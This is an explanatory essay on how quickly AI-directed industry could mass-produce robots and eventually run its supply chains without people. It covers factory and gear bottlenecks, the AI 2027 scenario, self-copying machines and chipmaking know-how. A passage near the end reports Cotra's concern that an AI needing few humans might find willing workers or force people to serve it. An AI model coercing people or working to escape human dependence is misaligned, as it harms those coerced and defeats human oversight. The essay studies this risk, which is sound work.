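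Robots do much worse when something unusual happens. The success rate of Xiaomi's robots in non-standard situations rose from almost 37% to just over 63% during the trial, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle to wider use is that robots struggle with new objects and places. A much more capable AI should also help most with this problem, since a person can usually work out how to hold an unfamiliar part.

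### A robot that breaks every week

Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. Whether such a robot is worth buying depends on how much work it does between failures. If its work is worth w dollars an hour, it runs for T hours between failures and each failure costs R dollars, then it earns

wT − R

dollars between one failure and the next. If R is larger than wT, the robot never pays for itself, even if it can do every task in the factory.

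Binder's robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. It does $5,040 worth of work a week, so without repairs it pays for itself in six weeks. If it broke down every week and each repair cost $1,000, it would pay for itself in about seven and a half weeks, which is still an excellent investment.

Today's humanoids do far less work in a week. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid from Figure worked ten-hour shifts, five days a week. In a Chinese bearing factory, a robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A robot working those hours at that speed would do about 20 hours of human work a week, worth $600. If it broke down weekly and each repair cost $500, it would take nearly six years to earn back $30,000. If each repair cost $700, it would lose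 $100 a week.

Manufacturers have published very little about how often their robots fail. City News Service reports that the robots in the bearing factory have met the required standard for mean time between failures, the average running time before a breakdown, but does not give the figure. About a dozen of them handled 60,000 parts in a year, running for around 1,000 hours. That is probably the total for the whole group, because one robot working at the usual speed would need 600 to 700 hours to handle that many parts. Each robot may therefore have run for less than 100 hours. Леви notes that Xiaomi has not disclosed how long its robots run without failing or what their errors cost.

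The BMW trial is more informative. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and over 90,000 sheet-metal parts loaded over 11 months. Figure says there were few hardware failures but does not give a number. The forearm failed most often, because it had to fit three joints and their electronics into a small, hot space, and Figure redesigned the wrist for its next robot. Figure's targets were more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions per shift. Levi reports these as results, but Figure's account does not support that.

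Better control would help with some of this. A robot that worked at human speed for 20 hours a day would do seven times as much in a week as the slow, single-shift robot, so the same repair bill would matter much less. Robots could also repair one another. If each needed eight hours of repair a week, that would take only about 5% of the fleet's time, although someone would still have to supply the parts. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could keep replacing them even if they broke every week, but he thinks a whole economy would need far more.

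Better control would help less with the limits of the parts themselves. The company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. At one bend a second, that many bends would take 231 days. Engineers can bend wires faster and test many designs at once, but they can't learn everything about wear from a simulation. Batteries are a smaller problem in a factory. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, but wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours, and a robot bolted to the floor can use mains power.

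Poor durability is also a reason not to expand production too early. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, who led work on its Atlas humanoid, warned that if a company builds hundreds of thousands of robots before they are reliable, every one of them will be a headache. His warning appears in Money Today's *로봇 춤 넘어 진짜 '공장 직원' 됐다* (2026), a Korean report from a robotics conference in Boston.

### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

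Lee bases much of his forecast on two machines that spread more slowly than he expected. Holson makes the same comparison, noting that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but that he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

Control seems to have caused most of that delay. Cars were already durable, and mechanics everywhere knew how to repair them. Lee himself calls driverless cars "more of a software progress story". He says that about ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people who tried to extrapolate could not predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Xiaomi's progress is also hard to extrapolate. It cut its failures almost fivefold in four months, and at that pace it would reach 99.99% in about 13 more months, but the remaining failures are likely to be unusual cases.

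However, a forecast that assumes very capable AI should exclude most of those 15 years. If an AI could have driven as well as a careful person from the first day, Waymo would only have needed to build its fleet and get approvals, which Lee still expects to take years. Robots in a fenced factory would need fewer permits, and their mistakes would be less likely to kill a bystander.

The sidewalk delivery robots are a better example of the problems that remain once a machine basically works. Rivière and Denain found that the robots still operate only in small zones in a few cities. Wheeled ones travel at about 7 kilometres an hour and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. Some companies pay workers in low-wage countries to monitor small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles, according to Hindustan Times. Far more capable AI could take over the monitoring and free some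 of the stuck robots, but it would not make a lunch delivery worth much more, and someone would still have to collect and repair the broken robots.

Neither machine has to pick up or move objects, so in that respect both comparisons make the problem look easier for humanoids than it is. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off course without harm when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Unlike streets, however, factories have owners who can rearrange them to suit the robots. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that packs goods into storage compartments, works at close to human speed in an area without people and calls for a person when it meets an item it can't handle.

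## How soon could existing factories produce millions of robots?

Even if an AI could control a robot as well as a person controls their own hands, companies would still have to make the robots. Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly companies could make them if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs and everyone wanted to buy them. They assumed human managers and left out robots that build robots, so production might be faster than they estimated with a superintelligent manager or a workforce of robots.

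| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling at this pace, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers buy to inspect and guard sites. Chinese makers' prices for quadrupeds are more than 90% lower than those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and their cheapest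 models now sell for about $1,600.

### What wars did to production

Wars show how fast factories can expand when demand jumps. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War reached its height, then 2.8-fold a year. Yearly growth in tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold in the United States and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold in the Soviet Union. Denain and Rivière find that in the cases most like robot-making, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

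They apply this to a surge in demand at the end of 2027. By then they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year, with production doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. A wartime acceleration would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth gives

200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

humanoids a year. They round this to between 10 and 30 million by the end of 2030.

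Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in these comparisons, so companies might invest more than wartime governments did. But those governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Even with wartime money and urgency, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. During the war in Ukraine, makers of small piloted drones expanded faster, going from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, although building a drone takes far less specialised equipment than building a humanoid.

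### Factories and gears

Building a factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, and sometimes only 6 to 9. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in 8 months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so companies there would do better to convert car plants. Ford converted a very large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

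Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space robots would need on RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by Agility. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take around 40,000 people and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, a small workforce for such a large industry. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so their estimate assumes that its output will rise at least 12-fold in the same space.

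Parts are a bigger problem than buildings, and the scarcest are reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. The fairly simple humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for

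3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, common in robot elbows, give the same limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year, because manufacturers make about 2 million of these reducers a year and each robot needs four. That is about 30 times as many humanoids as factories made in 2025, but to reach it, robot makers would have to buy every reducer made, leaving none for other industries.

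Other parts would run short soon afterwards. Factories now make enough torque sensors, which measure the twisting force at a joint, for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. These estimates may be too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not run short, since other industries already buy them in enormous numbers.

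Reducers are far easier to make than computer chips. Their gears must be accurate to micrometres rather than nanometres, and the factory doesn't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. They think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More elaborate hands would reduce the number of robots this output could supply. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if most makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple. But warehouses and light factories, which will probably buy first, can use robots with simple grippers.

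Companies would spend much of 2028 adding capacity, so a surge at the end of 2027 would leave only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by then. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the new factories open on time. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. For quadrupeds, which need fewer precision gears, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year.

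Even these human-run estimates are rather fast compared with Lee's, which allows 10 to 20 years for the first 100 million or more robots. If production reached 2 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million about eight years after the surge in demand. Starting from 10 million a year, it would take about six years. These calculations ignore robots that wear out and assume that suppliers keep up with every doubling.

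### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which production expands much faster. AI becomes far better than people at every mental task at the end of 2027, and a year later, new factories it directs are making a million robots a month.

That is 12 million robots a year, only a little more than Denain and Rivière find plausible for humanoids three years after a surge in demand. So the two forecasts differ much more on timing than on numbers. They also cover different kinds of robots. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that humanoids would be only one kind of robot the AI built, and that it would also want mining robots, construction robots, driverless vehicles and factory robots.

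The one-year figure is based on Willow Run, Ford's wartime bomber plant. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained the reasoning in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The forecasters looked for the fastest industrial conversion in history and chose the bomber programme, which took about three years. They then guessed that superintelligent AI could do the same kind of job three times as fast if everything went right.

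Willow Run had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander expects superintelligent AI to have all of these. He also thinks it could avoid delays from silly mistakes and bureaucracy, which made the wartime programme "kind of a comedy of errors". He argues that AI could also give each part of a project more attention than a human manager can. Elon Musk speeds up his companies by questioning workers about individual parts, but he has only so many hours in a day. If a rocket has 10,000 parts in its supply chain, an AI could assign a copy of itself to each one.

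The wartime growth rates provide a rough check on the estimate. If factories were making 200,000 humanoids a year when the AI started, production would have to grow 60-fold to reach a million a month. Three years of growth at the wartime rate for American fighters would multiply production by 22, and at the rate for American tanks by about 90. An AI that could fit three years of wartime growth into one might therefore achieve the 60-fold increase in a year, but nobody has measured how much superintelligent management would speed up a factory.

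Patel objected that bombers were much simpler than humanoid robots. Alexander replied that bomber factories were also much simpler than a modern car factory. His reply works well for assembly plants, which companies now build or convert in well under three years, but less well for parts. Twelve million humanoids of the kind Denain and Rivière describe would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times what the world makes today. Suppliers would have to order and install gear-making machines and train people to use them, all within the same year. The AI could ease the shortage by designing robots with fewer or simpler joints, and *AI 2027* assumes that it designs robots that are cheaper to make. Someone would still have to test the new design before 20 or so plants began to produce it.

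The schedule is also tight. Suppose the AI needed three months to buy the car plants and settle on a design, and each plant then took 6 to 10 months to convert. The first robots would come off the line between the 9th and the 13th month, leaving hardly any time to raise production to a million a month. Even if the AI made no mistakes, it would have to shorten the conversions or start from plants that other companies had already converted.

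Alexander is skeptical that AI could cut three years to one, but on Astral Codex Ten he gives the estimate some weight because his co-authors have studied the question more closely than he has. Forethought, which also expects an industrial explosion, thinks making millions of humanoids would take years even after someone had perfected the design.

Patel's forecast was for a later milestone, when the robot economy could keep going without people. He guessed about 2040, assuming superintelligent AI in early 2028 and a president eager to use it, but said he would need to work through the numbers. Kokotajlo summarized the disagreement as ten years versus one year.

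### Turning cars into robots by weight

For the number of robots, Alexander refers his readers to Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). Todd compares weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, which comes to 135 million tonnes. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If factories could convert half of their capacity, by weight, to robots, they could make

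0.5 × 135,000,000,000 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without the car factories, he expects it to take about 17 years if production doubled annually from 10,000. He guesses that superintelligent AI could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than anyone has done before.

The calculation shows that robots would need little of the car industry's metal, since a million 80-kilogram robots a month would weigh less than 1% of what car makers produce. But weight is a poor measure of how hard robots are to make. Building a billion humanoids a year, with six planetary reducers each, would take 6 billion reducers a year. That is 2,000 times today's output, and the presses that stamp car doors cannot make reducers. Todd himself warns that some input, such as a particular sensor, might run short.

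One of his readers made the point more strongly, writing that a car plant depends on a whole region of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own, and shuts down when one of them fails to deliver. Workers still build the most precise jointed machines by hand, and each robot would need time for testing and calibration. The reader concluded that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. That forecast is probably much too long for simple robots, because it assumes a robot with 240 separate joint movements, while the Unitree G1 has 29 joints. The warning about suppliers is sound, and it agrees with what Denain and Rivière found about reducers.

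### People directed by AI

Until robots are common, people would have to do the physical work of making them, following an AI's instructions. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that an AI could hire millions of people for this, including some who knew nothing about construction. In *AI 2027*, workers who have lost other jobs move to the new factories for very high pay.

Final assembly might not need much of this help. Plants assembling ten million humanoids a year would employ at most about 120,000 people, and most of the jobs would not require advanced skills, so companies could train workers during construction. AI instruction would probably matter more for suppliers, who would need many more people able to set up precision machines and find out why a batch of gears had failed.

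Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour covers the whole economy, and its three factors come from different sources. The doubling for better workers comes mainly from studies of how much output varies among people in the same manual job. These suggest that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, and Forethought assumes that good instructions could bring nearly everyone up to that level. The threefold gain for better management comes from studies of how much productivity varies among firms. A firm well above average (by two standard deviations) is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as a typical one.

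Neither gain is certain to transfer. An AI can tell a slow worker what the best worker knows, but it can't give them the same strength or years of practice. The best firms also tend to own better equipment. Forethought allows for this by comparing typical firms with very good ones rather than the most exceptional ones, but instructions alone would not supply the equipment. The two gains may also overlap, since good firms are productive partly because they hire good workers.

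The doubling of the workforce is the weakest of the three. One reader of Forethought pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Even if every office worker switched to manual work, the manual workforce would still fall far short of doubling, and many might prefer to live on unemployment payments. Another reader, David Manheim, thought the estimate could be too low because it assumes workers' output follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times more productive than the rest, copying them would bring a much larger gain. Todd replied that studies of output usually find something like a bell curve, except in elite office jobs.

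With the lowest figures for workers and firms, and nobody changing jobs, output would rise about 2.7-fold. With the highest figures and twice as many manual workers, it would rise 14-fold. This gain would happen only once, and even a tenfold rise is only a little more than three doublings. It could still help a lot in making the first few million robots, if the supply of machines and materials kept up with the workers.

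### Money and permission

Investors would have good reason to pay for all this. Todd estimates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour before repairs, electricity and computing. He expects the full cost to eventually fall below $1 an hour. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than the combined value of all American car companies other than Tesla, so an AI company might be able to buy the factories it needed.

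Building machines and training workers to build robots would take time, even with plenty of money. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for both, which would push up the prices of physical goods at first. The bidding would also make idle factories worth reopening and might draw more people into factory work. He modelled this transition using American industrial statistics. In his results, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. That is closer to the pace Denain and Rivière describe than to a million a month after one year.

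Companies would also need permission to build. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both waive most regulations in special economic zones and let the AI plan production there. Alexander told Patel that if the zones were in deserts, buses could bring in the workers. Wartime America did something similar when it built a giant factory in a remote area and housing for its workers at the same time. But the first robots would probably come from existing car plants, which are in ordinary cities. Alexander suggests that small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit might be enough for some of these plants.

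Alexander expects governments to agree because they would fear falling behind. On Astral Codex Ten, he imagines that full use of superintelligent AI makes an economy grow 50% a year, while half-hearted use gives 25%. If two equal countries chose differently, one would be 20% larger after a year and about two and a half times as large after five. Most governments could probably tolerate a 20% gap, but few would accept the gap after five years. Alexander conceded to Patel that without this rivalry, the AIs would be more likely to wait in their data centre until somebody gave them permission to act.

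The best-known case for slow adoption comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will change the economy profoundly but gradually, roughly as electricity did. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and inventing methods faster does little to help organisations and laws adapt sooner.

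Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the cost of the delay is obvious. Better software would not fix that, because the institutions that run the system have to agree to change it. They also think many of these limits should exist, because the limits give people time to shape how AI is used. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, but their argument about adoption does not depend on that view.

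How well it applies to robots depends on who has to agree. Air traffic control is a shared public system, and a mistake can kill hundreds of people. The owner of a fenced robot factory can change the production line without asking anyone else. A new factory also avoids the main problem that slowed electrification, which was that owners had to rearrange plants designed for steam engines before electric motors paid off. But the factory would still need planning permission, a connection to the power grid and perhaps the consent of a trade union, and an AI could not grant itself any of those.

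*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. A later joint statement by writers from both camps, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), did not resolve this disagreement. One side still expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and the other expects gradual improvement from year to year.

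Binder thinks regulation and slow adoption would delay growth but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in the next state. If the United States refused them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the robots, and the reward for breaking the agreement would keep growing. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or railways did, because hiring them would be more like taking on skilled staff than adopting an unfamiliar machine.

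This is a strong argument against a permanent halt, although it depends on at least one willing country having the necessary factories and suppliers. It gives much less support to the timing in *AI 2027*. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. Once such an AI exists, that uncertainty is gone, and a four-year delay would turn a one-year expansion into a five-year one. The delay would probably be shortest in China, where companies can build a factory in 6 to 9 months and reducer makers, robot makers and their customers often work in the same industrial districts.

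## Could machines run the whole supply chain without people?

Even if factories made a million robots a month, AI would still depend on people as long as people made the robots' chips, bearings and steel. To run without people, the machines would need complete closure, which means making all their own parts, materials and energy. As *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out, they would also have to make every tool used to make those parts. Human industry as a whole already does this, but with billions of people working in it, and nobody has built a set of machines that can do it without them.

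### Von Neumann's spare parts

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to study what a machine would need to copy itself. He imagined one with an arm and a memory tape, surrounded by an endless supply of loose parts. The machine follows the tape, picking up a part and checking whether it is the right one. If it is, the machine attaches it to the growing copy. Otherwise, it throws the part back. At the end it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

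Von Neumann's machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as data to copy without interpreting it. The description on the tape therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on forever. This problem had seemed to rule out machines that copy themselves. Von Neumann later gave a formal proof for an imaginary machine on a grid of squares.

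Von Neumann showed that self-copying is logically possible, but his machine is supplied with fairly advanced parts. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) gives an extreme example. If a robot only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot, reproduction would be trivial. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) applies the same reasoning to real robots that assemble copies of themselves from modules. The modules already contain motors, sensors and microprocessors, so most of the difficult work happened in the factories that made them.

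Humanoids that assembled other humanoids from bought parts would still depend on the people who made those parts. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with only 100 people to supervise, according to Freitas and Zachary (1981). Even with no staff, the plant would have needed steel, bearings and electronics from companies that employed people.

### NASA's lunar factory

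In 1979 a NASA workshop considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of equipment. It estimated that this would take 6,000 years if the equipment made only solar cells, but less than 20 years if it first made more equipment. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, said the same year that the technology already existed and that developing such equipment might take "a decade or so".

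The next summer, a NASA study produced a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon. Freitas, whose design for a self-copying starship came out the same year, was one of the four people who worked on it. A "seed" of 100 tonnes would land and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Its robots would pave the ground, dig up soil, extract metals, cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. In a year the factory would make another 100 tonnes of machinery, enough for a second factory.

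The team assumed that the factory would weigh 100 tonnes and copy itself in one year. It chose the weight partly because NASA could expect to land that much, roughly the load of four Apollo missions. It then estimated that making 100 tonnes of equipment a year would take between 63 and 146 tonnes of machinery. That range is consistent with the assumptions, but NASA calls the numbers crude, so they are poor evidence that a real factory could copy itself in a year.

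Frosch left in 1981 and NASA never funded the project, according to Freitas and Merkle's 2004 review of self-copying machines. His forecast failed, but without funding it was hardly tested. Metzger and colleagues argue that commercial industry has since developed much of the technology. The excavators in their lunar plan weigh 0.35 tonnes, compared with 4.4 tonnes for the mining robots in the 1980 design.

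Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a factory could reach 90 to 96% closure for some products. Engineers call the missing 4 to 10% "vitamin parts" because the factory must get them from outside, as people must with vitamin C. These parts are typically light and hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle report that the NASA team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, and that its seed included a chip plant of about 7 tonnes.

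The last few percent of closure would require by far the most soil processing. For 90% closure, robots would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. For 100%, they would have to process 45 kilograms if the factory used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 kilograms if it used the 84 elements found in American industry. Designers could therefore avoid most of this processing by doing without rare materials, although the machines might then work less well.

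Parts raise a similar problem. Suppose a factory contains N kinds of part, and the machines that make them contain r × N new kinds, where r is a fixed fraction. Those new parts need machines with r² × N further kinds, and so on, for a total of

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r).

A factory with 1,000 kinds of part needs 2,000 in all if r is 0.5, and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. The list does end for Earth's industry, which makes all its own machines. But Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and nobody seems to have established it since.

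Ford came close to closure for a single product. Its River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle say it made nearly 100% of the parts. But a car is much simpler than the factory that makes it, and Ford still needed a huge workforce.

### Printers that print their own parts

The best-known attempt at a self-copying machine on Earth is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, used one to print a set of its own plastic parts and built a working copy with them. The copy then printed one of its own parts. Not counting fasteners, the printer made 48% of its parts. It could not make its motors, cables, heating element or some of its electronics. Sells thought that three new printing heads could eventually raise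 the share to 94%, but the printer would still be unable to make its motors and some electronics.

His percentage counts parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. Weighting the parts by how hard they were to make would have given a far lower figure. People also had to assemble the copies. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) defends this as a sensible division of labour, since machines make parts accurately and without tiring but struggle with tasks that a small child can do. The paper estimates that about 4,500 of the printers existed after two and a half years.

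Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) reports that very few 3D printer owners printed more printers, because buying a mass-produced one was cheaper. That counts against the idea of a household machine that copies itself, but much less against an automated economy, which could make motors in one factory and chips in another, as today's economy does. Only the economy as a whole would need to be able to make all of its own machines and parts.

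### What a missing 1% does to growth

High closure may not be enough for long. If a share f of each machine's mass has to come from outside, and outsiders supply at most M tonnes a year, then

new machinery per year ≤ M / f.

If 1% of the mass of new machinery must be imported and imports stay at 10,000 tonnes a year, output cannot exceed one million tonnes a year (10,000 / 0.01).

An industry with 100,000 tonnes of machines that can build their own weight in a year would double four times, to 1.6 million tonnes, before reaching the limit. It would then add a million tonnes a year, so ten years from the start it would have 7.6 million tonnes, compared with 102 million without the limit. If machines wear out after ten years, the total can never exceed 10 million tonnes.

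Reducing the imported share to 0.1% would raise the limit tenfold, but that allows only 3.3 more doublings. The industry can keep growing exponentially only if it starts making the imported parts itself or if imports grow exponentially too. If imports doubled every five years, output of new machinery would eventually double every five years as well, however fast the robots could build everything else.

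The limit would be most severe on the Moon, where every import needs a rocket. Metzger and colleagues found that making nearly everything on site is vastly easier than making everything there, but that within a few decades a growing lunar industry would need so many chips that launching them would cost too much. On Earth, today's human-staffed suppliers could provide the missing 1% for the first few million robots, so the limit would become serious only later.

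### Chip-making without the chip-makers

Designs for self-replicating machines leave out chipmaking more often than any other step. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) concludes that a spacecraft could in theory copy all its systems, but still has it bring its circuitry from Earth. One reason is weight, since Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine might weigh about 35,000 times as much as its product, or several tonnes of equipment for a few ounces of chips. That weight is a good reason to leave the machine out of a small lunar seed, but it matters much less on Earth, where chip plants already exist.

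On Earth, the harder problem may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have but manuals don't record. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after details as specific as the settings that keep one machine from causing a particular fault.

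Cotra replied that AI companies would already have trained their systems on this work, because automating it would be profitable. She also said that a generally intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Training on the work itself is the better answer if automation happens gradually. An AI could watch the experts for years, ask them questions and see what happened when they changed a setting, whereas in Lee's scenario every expert disappears on the same day. The chip companies would have to allow this, and Lee doubted that they had much to gain. They would save some salaries, but he assumed that machines already did most of the routine work and that a plant without people might not run much faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can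 make, and Collier, who was interviewing them, added that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build plants in the United States. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable. If a lack of expertise limits how many can be built, then by his own argument companies have a strong reason to teach that expertise to an AI.

If the experts were gone, an AI could learn only by trial, and how fast it learned would depend on how long each trial took. If a test batch took three months to go through a plant, 20 trials in a row would take five years. The AI could run many trials in parallel, but it would have to wait for a result before designing any trial that depended on it.

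An AI might not need to restore today's industry. Chipmakers chose their current methods to keep chips cheap, and simpler methods exist. A machine that draws circuits with a beam of electrons is much easier to build than the most advanced machines that print them with light, and it can draw finer details. It is also extremely slow, so chipmakers don't use it to mass-produce ordinary chips, but robots could build huge numbers of these machines if they had no better choice. The AI would have less to learn this way, though it would still need very pure silicon, vacuum pumps and many chemical steps.

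Collier also asked about the thousands of less valuable products further up the supply chain, which companies have less reason to automate one at a time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work on all of them at around the same time, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. If she is wrong, the supply chain could still need people to make some cheap, neglected product.

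### Thousands of people or millions?

Cotra also asked how many people AI would need before it could do without them entirely. She suggested that thousands might be enough to do the odd jobs that its millions of robots could not. Lee thought it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, although he wasn't sure of the number.

His reason was that the work is spread across many places. People work in mines and forests, climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Even if a robot does 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there for the other 1%. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on site at all times takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A thousand people could cover only about 240 sites.

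This is a good argument against a workforce of a few thousand, as long as many sites have some task that robots can't do. It is weaker if the tasks can wait, because one crew could then travel between dozens of mines. The AI could also use fewer, larger sites and stockpile spare parts. Neither Cotra nor Lee had counted the sites. Cotra said she wanted someone to map the whole process of making and running AI and track how many people it needs over time. She thinks the number matters for safety, because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people might find enough who were willing to work for it, or force people to.

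### The last task in twenty

Economists have a general version of Lee's objection. If every product depends on many tasks, the few that machines cannot do will hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". In their model, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and on a number σ that measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ below 1. For σ = ½, a convenient example, their formula becomes

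1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

With 20 tasks that each produce 20 units, Y is 1. If machines make the output of 19 tasks unlimited while the last stays at 20 units, Y rises only to 20. If σ is close to zero, so that products need all the tasks in nearly fixed proportions, Y barely rises.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, 87% of productivity growth in the US private business sector up to 2023 would have disappeared. This fits the idea of weak links well, since better machines helped little unless they also spread to more tasks. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

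In simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Binder replies that workers can move to the tasks machines can't yet do. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, five to each. Machines take over 19 of the tasks, and the 95 workers who did them join the five on the last one. That task now has 20 times as many workers, so total output can grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limits it. If output doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. Binder thinks someone would probably have automated the last task by then.

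His reply assumes that the freed workers can and will do the last task, and that they live near it or can move there. If only a quarter of the 95 could switch, the last task would have about 29 workers and output could grow no more than about sixfold. If the last task were tuning chip-making machines and only five people knew how, output could not grow until they had taught others.

If a very capable AI were directing the workers, however, they would probably need little expertise for the remaining tasks, which would mostly be awkward physical jobs such as crawling under a building with a cable. Distance would be a bigger problem than lack of skill, as would any law that reserved a job for a few licensed people.

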